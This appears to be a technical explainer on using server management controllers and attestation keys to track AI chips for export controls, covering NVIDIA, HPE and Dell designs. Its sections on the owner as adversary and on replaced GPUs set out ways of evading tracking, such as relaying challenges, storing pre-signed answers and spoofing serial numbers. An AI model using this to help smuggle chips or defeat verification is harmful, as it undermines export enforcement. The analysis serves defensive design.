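# Baseboard management controllers as holders of AI server identity

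## What a baseboard management controller (BMC) is and why it might hold a server's identity

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main circuit board. An administrator can use it remotely to switch the server on or off, read its temperatures, see its screen, install an operating system, or replace its firmware (the software stored in a device's own flash memory that runs when the device starts). This is useful in data centres, where few people work among thousands of machines. The BMC runs separately from the host (the server's main processors and operating system), so it still works when the host has crashed.

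The BMC is largely separate from the host. *Lights Out*, Moore's slide deck on BMC security, lists the BMC's own processor, memory, flash storage, copy of Linux and user accounts. The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts when the server is plugged in, before any host software runs, and keeps running after the host shuts down until mains power is cut. Reinstalling the host's operating system or swapping its disks doesn't change the BMC. The BMC has its own network port on some boards and shares the host's network card and cable on others.

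The BMC is still linked to the host in several ways. A command channel lets host software query and configure the BMC. The BMC can present itself to the host as a USB keyboard or a bootable disk, and on some models it can read and write part of the host's memory. A separate management bus connects the BMC to the network card, the power supplies and the GPUs, and the BMC gets all its information about the GPUs over this bus. None of these links does much checking. Moore finds that neither the host nor the BMC authenticates the other, and that the bus path checks no credential beyond attachment to the bus. In OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, a program with full rights on the host can create a BMC account without knowing any BMC password.

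Administrators reach the BMC over the network mainly through IPMI or Redfish. IPMI, the older protocol, dates from the late 1990s and carries short binary commands such as "power on". In Moore's 2026 scan, 40,634 machines on the public internet still responded to it. Redfish is the current web interface. A management program sends an ordinary web request and gets back structured text with details such as the server's model, serial number and firmware versions.

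### Signatures, certificates and attestation

A serial number in a Redfish reply is just text that anyone who controls the BMC can change. Proving identity requires cryptography, specifically digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures but not to make new ones.

Manufacturers protect firmware by signing each release. The device stores the manufacturer's public key and refuses any firmware whose signature does not match. If the device checks signatures only during updates, it misses firmware that somebody writes straight to the flash chip. Checking at every start catches such firmware, but only if an attacker cannot rewrite the part that does the checking. Engineers call that part the root of trust, meaning the hardware that all the other checks rely on to behave correctly.

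An identity key uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. It is a private key that belongs to only one device. The manufacturer issues a certificate for it, a short file that contains the device's name and public key and is signed by the manufacturer. Usually, a closely guarded root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, perhaps one for a product line, and the intermediate key signs the certificates of individual devices. A verifier who trusts only the root key can then check each signature in this certificate chain, from the root to a single device.

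An attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. The verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The device takes fingerprints of its firmware, signs them together with the nonce, and returns the result with its certificate chain. The verifier checks the chain, then the signature, then that the nonce is the one it just sent, and finally compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware. Without the nonce, an owner could record one valid response and replay it for years.

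A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key produced the answer, but not that the fingerprints are correct. If an attacker has already replaced the code that takes the fingerprints, the device will sign a false list and every cryptographic check will pass.

### Why tracking a chip requires identity

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but chips still get there through resellers in third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Inspectors can visit a data centre and read serial numbers, but a sticker is easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment of three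 men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme filled a facility with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

Attestation can also help a verifier check a chip's location remotely. In a delay-based check, a landmark server at a known, trusted location sends a nonce to the chip and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes delay-based schemes as the most promising approach, ideally combined with a central registry of chips. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals do not get through data-centre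 walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

The arithmetic is short. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the key that signed the answer is at most

distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

from the landmark. A round trip of 2 ms puts the key within about 200 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a key in Shenzhen could not answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur over fibre in under 25 ms, whatever its owner did to the network.

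Timing can prove that a key is near but not that it is far away, because congestion, a detour or a slow processor can also delay the answer. Slow processing is a particular concern if the signer is a BMC or a small security chip. If the signer needs 50 ms to compute a signature, then even with a network round trip of only 2 ms, the answer takes 52 ms. The circle that could contain the key then has a radius of 5,200 km, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur can no longer rule out Beijing. Designers can avoid this by timing a quick reply that depends on a secret agreed beforehand and collecting the slow signature afterwards, but the protocol has to include that step from the start.

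The 200 km figure also assumes ordinary fibre. A signal through air covers nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would make the circle's radius 50% larger. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private lines, deliberate detours and the takeover of a landmark server among the ways to evade a delay check. Fast lines are still limited by the speed of light, but they can defeat a check calibrated on normal internet routes, which are slower, because the verifier will have drawn the circle too small. Taking over a landmark server is worse, because whoever controls its clock can report any time.

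Even if the landmarks are honest and the margins generous, the check only bounds the distance to the key, while export controls are concerned with the GPUs. If the key is inside the GPU chip, as it is in NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the key moves with the GPU. If the key is elsewhere in the server, the verifier learns where that part is but nothing about the GPUs, unless something ties the two together.

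US law may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips use some means of detecting diversion. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the bill to the year-end defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes Scott's support as the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December, so the Act was not yet law.

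Huizenga (2026) offered one version of the Act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June for the House defence bill. The amendment covers computers as well as bare chips. It lists location checks through a trusted landmark server as one acceptable mechanism, alongside on-site audits and periodic attestations by a reliable company. Under its interpretation clause, the amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware. That leaves room for a scheme that keeps its key in parts servers already contain, without obliging the Department to choose one.

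### The case for the BMC

Published proposals mostly put the key in or next to the AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that manufacturers give each chip a unique secret key and store it in a trusted platform module (a small security chip that guards keys) or something similar. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider newly manufactured chips with the function built in, or a secondary processor added alongside existing chips. A BMC is arguably a secondary processor that servers already have. No published proposal appears to name the BMC as the holder of the tracking key, so the case for it has to rest on what the hardware can do.

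The most obvious advantage of the BMC is that practically every data-centre server already has one, with a network connection and software for answering remote requests. Some manufacturers already give theirs a certificate at the factory. A tracking scheme that used BMCs would not have to wait for a new generation of GPUs.

A BMC also helps because it runs independently of the host. The host runs the customer's software, which a data centre that rents out whole servers may not control. A BMC can answer a location check without installing anything on the host or interrupting work on the GPUs, even while the host is off. Avellar and Grunewald note that a delay-based check cannot work during shipping and warehousing, because the chips must be installed and on a network before they can reply. A BMC narrows that gap slightly, since a server in a storeroom would need only mains power and a network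 cable, but a server in a crate still could not reply.

Another argument for using the BMC is that manufacturers regularly issue new firmware for it, so they could add a location protocol to machines that customers already own and correct it later. This would fit a law that accepts location checks in software or firmware, as the June text of the Chip Security Act does. This argument should also worry a security engineer the most, because if the firmware can use the identity key, so can whoever controls the firmware. Security therefore depends on the signature check that keeps unapproved firmware out.

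The remaining argument for using the BMC is that it would reduce the number of identities an operator has to register. AI servers commonly have eight GPUs, so one answer from the BMC could stand for all eight, and an operator with 100,000 GPUs would register 12,500 identities instead of 100,000. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a delay-based scheme at under $1 million for firmware development plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Transformer gives the basis of the yearly figure as 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. The number of landmarks depends on geography and hardly at all on how many keys they test, so registering fewer identities would do little to reduce that cost. The operator would mostly save paperwork and false alarms, with fewer certificates to enrol and fewer records to correct after repairs. The drawback of using the BMC is that the verifier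 gets a statement about a circuit board and has to infer that the eight GPUs, which are worth far more, are present.

### The owner as adversary

Most security work on BMCs assumes that the attacker is an outsider and the owner is the victim. Under that assumption, it makes sense to rate a flaw as less serious if the attacker must first log in as an administrator or open the case. In chip tracking, however, the owner may be the one with a reason to cheat. The owner has the administrator password and physical access to the server, and can take it out of its rack for a month without anyone asking why. Flaws that require a login or physical access therefore still matter for chip tracking.

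The Super Micro indictment shows why this is a practical concern. One of the three accused was an executive of the company and another was a senior employee. Scher and Thiergart assume an even stronger opponent, a well-resourced state that wants to break an agreement it has signed. Even the owner normally lacks the manufacturer's private signing keys. Without them, nobody can issue a genuine certificate for a fake device or sign altered firmware, though the keys could leak or the device could check signatures badly.

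A scheme can be worth having even if it can be broken. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism is useful if it makes evasion costly enough, and Huizenga would require the Commerce Department to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism at scale. Scale matters because a method that takes a laboratory and a week per server might work for someone hiding ten servers, but it would be impractical for ten thousand. A script could be run on all ten thousand with little extra work.

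An owner can misuse an identity key in three ways. The owner can copy the key, extracting it so that a second device can sign as the first. The owner can move the part that holds the key to another machine or place. Or the owner can relay the verifier's challenge to the device that holds the key elsewhere and return its answer.

A delay check limits relaying, because the detour takes time. It is useless against copying, because the copy can sit beside the landmark while the original and its GPUs are in another country. It also fails against moving if the part can be separated from the GPUs, since it then gives the true position of the part but not of the GPUs. Relaying becomes easy again when nobody times the answer. An inspector who stands in front of a replica server in Malaysia and asks it to attest could receive a valid reply from the real machine in Shenzhen, a few hundredths of a second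 late.

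## NVIDIA HGX, DGX and GB200: which part holds which key

Whether a BMC's answer helps track GPUs depends on which chip signs it and which board that chip is on. NVIDIA sells data-centre GPUs in three main forms. A DGX is a complete server designed by NVIDIA. An HGX is a large circuit board, commonly with eight GPUs, that companies such as Dell build into their own servers. A GB200 NVL is a whole rack. NVIDIA (2025) divides it into compute trays, which combine processors, GPUs and network devices, and switch trays, which connect the GPUs to one another.

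### Two boards and two management controllers

A DGX B300 has two main assemblies, each with its own management computer. The motherboard tray has the host's processors and the ordinary BMC, which NVIDIA calls the host BMC. The GPU tray is an HGX board with a second controller, the HGX management controller (HMC). The host BMC reaches the GPUs mostly through the HMC, both to read their temperatures and to update their firmware.

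Administrators update firmware differently on the two trays. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* for the DGX B300, they can separately update the motherboard tray's host BMC, its BIOS (the firmware that starts the host) and the security chip for each. To update any part of the GPU tray, they have to send one package to the whole HGX unit. The DGX B200 version of the document describes the same arrangement, and NVIDIA's guide to the DGX H100 and H200 also describes the two trays as separate assemblies.

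A technician can replace the motherboard tray in these assemblies and keep the GPU tray, or detach a single GPU module from the HGX board. A repaired server's host BMC may therefore have left the factory with different GPUs.

In servers that other companies build around an HGX board, the host BMC does not come from NVIDIA. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on the HGX H100 board explains that iDRAC, Dell's BMC, omits the board from its inventory by design when the server is off. This weakens one argument for using the BMC, that it can respond to a location check on standby power, because in that state Dell's BMC cannot report whether any GPUs are present.

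NVIDIA tries to keep the two controllers separate. The B300 guide rules out restart commands to the HMC for security reasons. But the Vulners vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that may let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. An owner who wants to cheat a tracking scheme already has the BMC access this requires, whereas an outside attacker would have to break into the BMC first.

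### External roots of trust

The host BMC is guarded by an external root of trust (eRoT), a separate chip that holds a key and checks the firmware of the part beside it. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about the H100's security processors, on boards that have an eRoT, it controls the flash chip that stores the GPU's firmware. The eRoT starts before the GPU and checks the firmware before a security processor inside the GPU runs it. That processor then repeats the check using code built into the GPU. The eRoT also controls updates to the flash chip, and it can attest to its own firmware and the flash contents without going through the host.

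Every eRoT has a certificate chain that leads back to an NVIDIA root key, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. This restriction helps chip tracking because neither the owner nor the server maker can issue a certificate that a verifier would accept. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, is more permissive. Its specification, *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), lets a device's owner add a certificate chain or replace the manufacturer's. That makes sense for a cloud company checking its own machines, but not when the owner is under suspicion.

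The eRoT chains follow DICE, a standard for deriving keys from a device's firmware. At each start, built-in code combines a secret unique to the device with a fingerprint of the firmware it is about to run:

key = *f*(device secret, fingerprint of firmware)

The function *f* is one-way, so nobody can recover the secret from the key. If somebody changes the firmware, the device derives a different key, and the certificate for that key contains a different fingerprint.

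NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card uses the same idea. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain that ends in a sixth-level certificate, whose key signs the card's attestations. This certificate contains a fingerprint of the firmware that the card normally runs, so a routine update would change it. The certificate above it contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first piece of replaceable firmware. To keep track of devices after each update, a registry would probably have to record a certificate higher up the chain than the last one.

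### The GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* is the company's fullest public description of such a system, but it covers the GB200 switch tray, which has no GPUs. It describes which parts of the tray can attest and how a verifier gets their responses.

| Part | Where the key is | What the signature covers | Route to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | eRoT | BMC firmware | Redfish on the BMC, or NVUE |
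| FPGA (a reprogrammable logic chip) | eRoT | FPGA configuration | Redfish on the BMC, or NVUE |
| The tray's CPU | eRoT | UEFI, the firmware that starts the CPU | Redfish on the BMC, or NVUE |
| Two NVSwitch chips | An eRoT for each | NVSwitch firmware | Redfish on the BMC, or NVUE |
| The tray's CPU | Trusted platform module (TPM) | Programs that load the operating system, and some UEFI settings | NVUE only |

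NVUE is the management interface of the switch's operating system. Counting both NVSwitch chips, the tray has six identity keys, five in eRoTs and one in the TPM. None is in the BMC's own processor. NVIDIA states that only the attesting part has access to its private key, so the BMC's apparent identity is that of the chip beside it.

All six use SHA-384 and ECDSA P-384. SHA-384 turns a firmware image of any size into a 384-bit fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the image produces a completely different fingerprint. ECDSA P-384 then signs the fingerprints together with the verifier's nonce.

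Each eRoT takes fingerprints of the two flash stores belonging to the part beside it, and of the two internal regions that contain the eRoT's own firmware. An attacker who tampers with the spare copy and waits for the device to switch over would therefore change a fingerprint. But the fingerprints cover only what is in flash, so they stay the same if an attacker takes over a running BMC and keeps the malicious code in working memory. This is a realistic concern, because NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security team built working exploits for data-centre BMC firmware.

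NVIDIA also certifies the TPM's key, through a chain described in its *TPM Certificates*. An NVIDIA root key certifies an intermediate key for TPMs, which certifies keys at individual manufacturing facilities, and those certify the devices. The tray's CPU is on a COM Express module, a small computer board that plugs into a larger one. If the module is removed, the TPM probably comes out with it, while the BMC and its eRoT stay in the tray.

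### A remote check, step by step

The eRoTs have no network connection of their own, so a remote verifier reaches them through the BMC. The BMC communicates with them over SPDM, the standard protocol a component uses to present its certificate and signed measurements (firmware fingerprints and related data).

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC's Redfish service and gets a list of the parts that can attest.
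2. The verifier requests the certificate chain of one eRoT. The eRoT provides it over SPDM, and the BMC makes it available through Redfish.
3. The verifier generates a 256-bit nonce and sends it to the BMC with a request for all of that eRoT's measurements.
4. The BMC opens a task and passes the request to the eRoT over the tray's internal management connection.
5. The eRoT signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key and returns the result to the BMC.
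6. The verifier checks the task's status from time to time, then downloads the signed result once the task is complete.
7. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root, then the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

In this exchange, the BMC collects and forwards signed measurements. It can refuse or delay a request, but without a private key it cannot change a measurement and keep the signature valid. Malicious code on the BMC could still request any number of genuine signatures from the eRoT, or forward the nonce to an eRoT in a different server and return that server's answer.

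The last step of NVIDIA's procedure would not catch this substitution. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* leaves serial numbers out of the reference values and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This is enough to check whether the firmware is genuine, since all healthy trays of the same model should match, but it also allows any of them to be swapped for another. A tracking scheme would have to record each device's certificate in advance and check that the same device responds every time.

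An honest owner's hardware could also fail the comparison. NVIDIA ships the BMC and FPGA firmware in one package and publishes reference values for the pair, so a tray with a new BMC image and an old FPGA image may match neither the old set nor the new one. The two NVSwitches can differ briefly during an update. A verifier would have to allow a retry before treating a mismatch as tampering.

Data centres are unlikely to give an outside verifier an account on their management network for the login in step 1, but the owner can log in, run the check and forward the result. The signature protects the contents in transit, provided that the verifier supplied the nonce.

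The wait in step 6 is a bigger problem for a delay-based location check, because the eRoT has to sign, the BMC has to finish its task, and the verifier has to detect that the result is ready. If this takes 200 ms, the key could be anywhere on Earth. NVIDIA designed this interface for checking firmware, so a location scheme would have to add a separate, fast reply that the verifier can time.

Palmer and colleagues also allow for a trusted BMC to be the verifier instead. The BMC checks each component's certificate and signature, then decides whether to admit the component to the server. A cloud company can reasonably do this with its own machines. For export controls, accepting only the BMC's verdict would be a mistake, because a remote verifier who receives "all eight GPUs are genuine" has to trust the BMC firmware that produced the message. A verifier who receives the components' original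 signed answers can check each one without trusting the BMC.

### Why the verifier must choose the nonce

In the Redfish check, the verifier supplies the nonce. NVUE makes it optional, and the BMC generates one if the request omits it. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, which covers BlueField network cards, requires the client to provide a fresh nonce with every request to prevent replay, but one of the page's two sample requests contains no nonce.

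If the BMC chooses the nonce, the verifier has no evidence of when the eRoT signed the answer. The answer still looks normal, because the nonce is random and the eRoT signs it as usual.

Suppose an owner collects 365 signed answers in an afternoon, each with a different nonce, and then ships the server abroad. An ordinary computer in the original data centre could submit one answer a day for a year. Every signature would be valid, and a check for repeated nonces would find none. The owner would not need to copy the key or stay in contact with the server. A delay check would also miss the move, because the computer storing the answers could be right next to the landmark.

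If the verifier sends its own nonce and rejects any answer without it, the stored answers become useless. This needs no new hardware, but it rules out designs in which the BMC gathers signed results on its own schedule and uploads them in a batch.

### Compute trays and HGX boards

Less is public about the boards with GPUs, which matter most for export controls. There appears to be no public attestation table like the switch tray's for the GB200 compute tray or for HGX boards. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a specification on managing the eight-GPU Hopper HGX board without going through the host, and another on GB200 NVL firmware, but gives only their reference numbers in NVOnline, NVIDIA's partner portal.

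Some of the switch tray's arrangement very likely applies to DGX and HGX systems too. NVIDIA's rule about certificates applies to all eRoTs, and the DGX B200 and B300 both have eRoTs for the host BMC and the BIOS, so those chips should have NVIDIA-certified keys. The protocol is also common across product lines. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists eRoTs, three generations of ConnectX network card, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink6 switch chip as supporting it. One sample request for BlueField names a network component with an HGX label, which suggests HGX boards accept the same Redfish request.

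The algorithms may differ in detail. A sample reply for BlueField lists SHA-512 as the fingerprint algorithm, with the same ECDSA P-384 signatures as the switch tray.

| Part of a GPU server | Location | Where its identity key is | How well NVIDIA documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host BMC (in a DGX) | Motherboard tray | eRoT | The DGX guides name the eRoT, and NVIDIA's general rule covers its certificate |
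| Host BIOS (in a DGX) | Motherboard tray | eRoT | Same as for the host BMC |
| HMC | GPU tray | Probably an eRoT | No public attestation table |
| GPU | Module on the GPU tray | Inside the GPU chip, with a second key in an eRoT on some H100 boards | Forum answers and attestation tools |
| BlueField network card | Card or board, depending on the server | One inside the card's main chip, one in an eRoT for the card's own BMC | Attestation guide |

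A server with a BlueField card therefore has another BMC, which has its own identity and sits on a part that may be removable. A verifier requesting a BMC certificate would have to specify which BMC.

The most important gap is in the link between the motherboard tray and the GPU board. On the switch tray, the eRoT beside the BMC signs a statement about the BMC's firmware. If the DGX version works the same way, a valid response from the host BMC's eRoT proves that a genuine motherboard tray is running approved BMC firmware, but it does not show which GPUs are attached. The HMC is better placed to provide that link because it is on the same board as the GPUs, but NVIDIA has not publicly described any signed statement from the HMC that lists them.

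### The GPU's own key and NVIDIA's fleet software

A GPU with an on-die key can identify itself without the BMC. According to the forum thread, one of the processors inside the H100 has two isolated partitions for this purpose, one that handles the SPDM messages and one that signs them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) gives a fuller account of the H100's security functions, pieced together from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking.

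On an H100 with an eRoT, the route of a verifier's request seems to determine which key signs the response. A request that bypasses the host reaches the eRoT, which attests to the contents of the GPU's flash, while a request through the host's driver reaches the GPU itself. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool, the GPU's evidence includes the nonce, the GPU's certificate, and its firmware and driver versions. NVIDIA's attestation software can collect this evidence whether or not the GPU is in confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator.

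NVIDIA's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, works through the host. It is a free service that monitors the health, configuration and integrity of data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer installs a small program, or agent, on each host. NVIDIA says the agent gets signed evidence from the GPU, and NVIDIA's remote service compares it with the expected values, daily or on demand. The service thus appears to rely on the GPU's on-die key, and the check does not use the BMC. Replacing the motherboard would not break the link between the key and the GPU, since both are on the same piece of silicon. However, the check works only if the host is running with the agent installed, and the owner controls both.

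Fleet Intelligence also offers its integrity check, called attestation, only on Blackwell GPUs and their successor, Vera Rubin, although it can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The limit seems to come from the service rather than the GPUs, because the sample output of NVIDIA's separate attestation tool shows evidence from a Hopper GPU.

Fleet Intelligence was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, and the company stressed that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products in US export audits. It remains optional for other customers. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement.

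NVIDIA's leverage here is commercial. An owner can remove the agent, but a GPU that stops reporting may attract an inspection, and a customer who refuses to install the agent may struggle to buy more GPUs. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, one reseller with an office in Malaysia told Martin (2026) that it would promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

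The service estimates location from server data and the delay in the server's communication with NVIDIA, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes the estimate as about as accurate as looking up an internet address. That is often enough to identify a country but not a building.

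NVIDIA does not explain in its announcements whether the GPU signs the reply that the service times. If it does, the delay limits how far the GPU can be from the service. If the agent on the host replies and the GPU signs its evidence separately, the delay only limits the distance to whichever computer runs the agent, and the owner could relay the signing request to a GPU in another country.

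## HPE and Dell: factory certificates held by the BMC

HPE and Dell already sell servers whose BMC leaves the factory with its own private key and certificate. HPE calls its BMC iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), and Dell calls its BMC iDRAC. Both companies also sign a list of the parts they put in a server. Such a list could link the BMC to the GPUs, a link missing from NVIDIA's public documents.

### HPE's identity key in iLO

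iLO's factory identity follows IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identities on networks. An 802.1AR identity is a key pair with a certificate for one device. The manufacturer can install one at the factory, known as an IDevID (initial device identifier), and the owner can add an LDevID (local device identifier) later. HPE (2024) describes iLO's factory identity as immutable and valid for life. Not every HPE server has one, because the customer has to include it in the order, according to HPE's *セキュアゼロタッチオンボーディング動画 解説資料*, a Japanese guide to setting up servers.

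The certificate names one server and does not list its processors, memory or GPUs. iLO stores the identity, but HPE's guide does not specify whether iLO generates the private key or the factory generates it and loads it into iLO. If the factory loads the key, it has existed outside iLO and could have been copied there, a risk that is avoided if iLO generates the key and never exports it.

HPE designed this identity for connecting new servers to protected networks. When a technician plugs in a new server, iLO uses its key to prove which server it is, and the network then admits the server. iLO can also use the certificate to connect to HPE's cloud management service over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In the TLS handshake, iLO signs data that includes a nonce from the service.

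This is close to what a tracking scheme needs. The BMC contacts a remote service and proves its identity without any software on the host, and the service already assigns each device to a single customer. HPE would still have to add a timed reply to check a device's location.

A tracking scheme would also have to require the factory certificate, because iLO uses an LDevID for network logins instead if the owner has added one. The verifier would need to check who signed the certificate rather than rely on its name, because HPE also calls the factory identity an LDevID on one generation of AMD-based servers.

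HPE servers with a TPM can have two more factory keys, a System IDevID for identifying the server and a System IAK (initial attestation key) for signing attestations. iLO provides the certificates for both, but their private keys are in the TPM.

### HPE's platform certificate

A platform certificate is a signed list of a server's hardware and firmware as HPE built it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), an industry standard, defines the format. The certificate is an attribute certificate, so it records facts about a device but contains no public key. HPE's signature protects the list from changes, and iLO does not let the owner update or delete it.

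Customers check the server against this list using HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool (PCVT). According to Prowess Consulting's *What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?*, a comparison that Dell hosts on its website, PCVT runs under Linux on the server, lists the parts it finds, and compares them with the certificate. It also checks that the certificates for the two TPM keys lead back to HPE's root key. Prowess Consulting lists no step in which the TPM must sign a challenge, so by its account the tool confirms that the certificates are genuine but not that the TPM they describe is present.

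HPE's guide does not mention GPUs when describing the platform certificate, or specify how the certificate identifies each part. PCVT probably reads serial numbers and similar details, since it lists the parts using ordinary software and none of them signs anything.

On most of HPE's Gen11 servers, iLO can use SPDM to get signatures from supported components and authenticate them. HPE lists storage controllers, network adapters and drives as examples, but not GPUs. The owner decides whether a failed check stops the server from starting. A pass shows that a component is genuine, but apparently not that it is the one HPE installed, so a genuine replacement would presumably pass too.

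Another HPE feature, Server Configuration Lock, checks at each start for changes to processors, memory and anything on PCIe, the standard connection for GPUs and other add-on cards. If something has changed, the server requires a password before it continues. This could stop a thief or a careless technician, but the customer has the password and can turn the feature off.

### Dell's Secured Component Verification

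Dell puts the parts list and the BMC's public key in the same certificate. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a security review that Dell commissioned, describes how the factory makes it:

1. A program on the finished server's host collects identifying details of the parts.
2. The factory requests a certificate that contains these details and the public key matching iDRAC's private key.
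3. Dell's signing system, which keeps its own keys in dedicated security hardware, signs the certificate.
4. The factory stores the certificate in iDRAC and runs the check once before shipping.

Each iDRAC9 has a unique private key in a hardware-backed store. NCC Group found that Dell's device-specific hardware keys make credentials substantially harder to extract and clone. Neither NCC Group's review nor HPE's guide specifies whether the BMC generates its private key or receives it from factory equipment.

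When the server arrives, the customer runs Dell's Secured Component Verification (SCV) program. SCV downloads the certificate from iDRAC and checks Dell's signature (Dell, 2020). It then challenges iDRAC to prove that it has the matching private key. Finally, SCV collects the current inventory and compares it with the certificate. In Prowess Consulting's test, these automated steps took nine seconds, which is fast enough for regular checks of a large fleet.

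Whether SCV covers GPUs is less clear. Dell's 2020 list had entries for the motherboard, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, iDRAC and the TPM. Dell (2022) adds PCIe add-on cards. Dell (2023) lists the PowerEdge XE9680, an AI server with eight GPUs, as a supported server but still has no separate entry for GPUs. A GPU on a plug-in card presumably counts as a PCIe add-on card, but the XE9680's GPUs are modules on a separate board and may or may not count. Dell has updated SCV many times since, reaching version 2.9.0 in September 2026 according to its *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* support page, and newer versions may list GPUs explicitly.

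GPUs do not seem to sign anything, even if they are in the inventory. NCC Group reports that only iDRAC and the TPM could attest remotely in 2021, and that only iDRAC's identity certificate was in the inventory. SCV compares a certificate's serial number for the TPM and relies on identifiers that software reads for other parts.

Dell's release notes for iDRAC9 suggest how this could work for GPUs. They list support for the field-replaceable unit (FRU) records of AMD's MI300X GPU and the board that carries it. A FRU record is a small block of stored data that typically includes a part number and serial number. iDRAC can read the record, but the GPU does not sign it.

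NCC Group says the signatures are missing because most component makers offered no strong attestation at the time. It expects SCV to use such signatures as they become available. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have the necessary keys, so Dell could now build a stronger version of SCV for them.

| Certificate | Where the private key is | What the certificate names | How it identifies GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
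| HPE iLO IDevID | iLO | One server | Does not list them |
| HPE System IDevID and IAK | TPM | One server | Do not list them |
| HPE platform certificate | Has no key of its own | The hardware and firmware HPE installed | Not specified in HPE's guide |
| Dell SCV certificate | iDRAC | The parts Dell installed, with iDRAC's public key | By an identifier that software reads, if it lists them at all |

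### Two replaced GPUs

Suppose a Dell server leaves the factory with eight GPUs, and its certificate lists their serial numbers as G1 to G8. The owner removes G7 and G8, sends them abroad, and installs two others, G9 and G10. An inspector then asks for an SCV check.

Dell's signature on the certificate is still valid, and iDRAC passes its challenge because the owner has not touched it. But the inventory now contains G1 to G6, G9 and G10, so SCV reports a mismatch and shows the expected details of G7 and G8 beside the detected details of G9 and G10. If an HPE server had a platform certificate listing the same eight GPUs, PCVT would report only that the platform components are invalid after the same swap, judging by Prowess Consulting's test. Neither tool would show the inspector where the missing GPUs went.

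If the two replacement GPUs report the serial numbers G7 and G8 and match any other recorded details, such as the model, SCV reports a match for all eight GPUs. PCVT would do the same if it also relies on serial numbers. Every signature is genuine, but Dell's covers only what was in the server at the factory, and iDRAC's proves only that iDRAC is still there.

The owner might not need to change the GPUs, because false data anywhere between the GPU and the checking program would have the same effect. A mild version of this problem can happen by accident. Dell warns that SCV will give incorrect data if someone removes a drive and runs the check before iDRAC has registered the removal.

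If the factory certificate recorded each GPU's public key, the inspector could send a nonce to all eight GPUs and check their signatures. The replacements could not sign as G7 and G8 without those GPUs' private keys, whatever serial numbers they reported. The inspector would also have to time the responses to limit relaying.

### What happens after a legitimate repair

An honest owner who replaces two failed GPUs gets the same mismatch as a smuggler. According to Dell's server guides, SCV does not cover part replacement, or sales through resellers that modify servers before delivery. For the PC version, Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* likewise excludes components added or changed after shipping. HPE tells customers to investigate whether a change was expected and approved, but customers cannot update the certificate afterwards, so a repaired server keeps a valid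 certificate with an outdated component list.

These mismatches would accumulate quickly in AI servers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of GPUs need replacing each year and that failures are independent. The share of eight-GPU servers with at least one mismatch after a year would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

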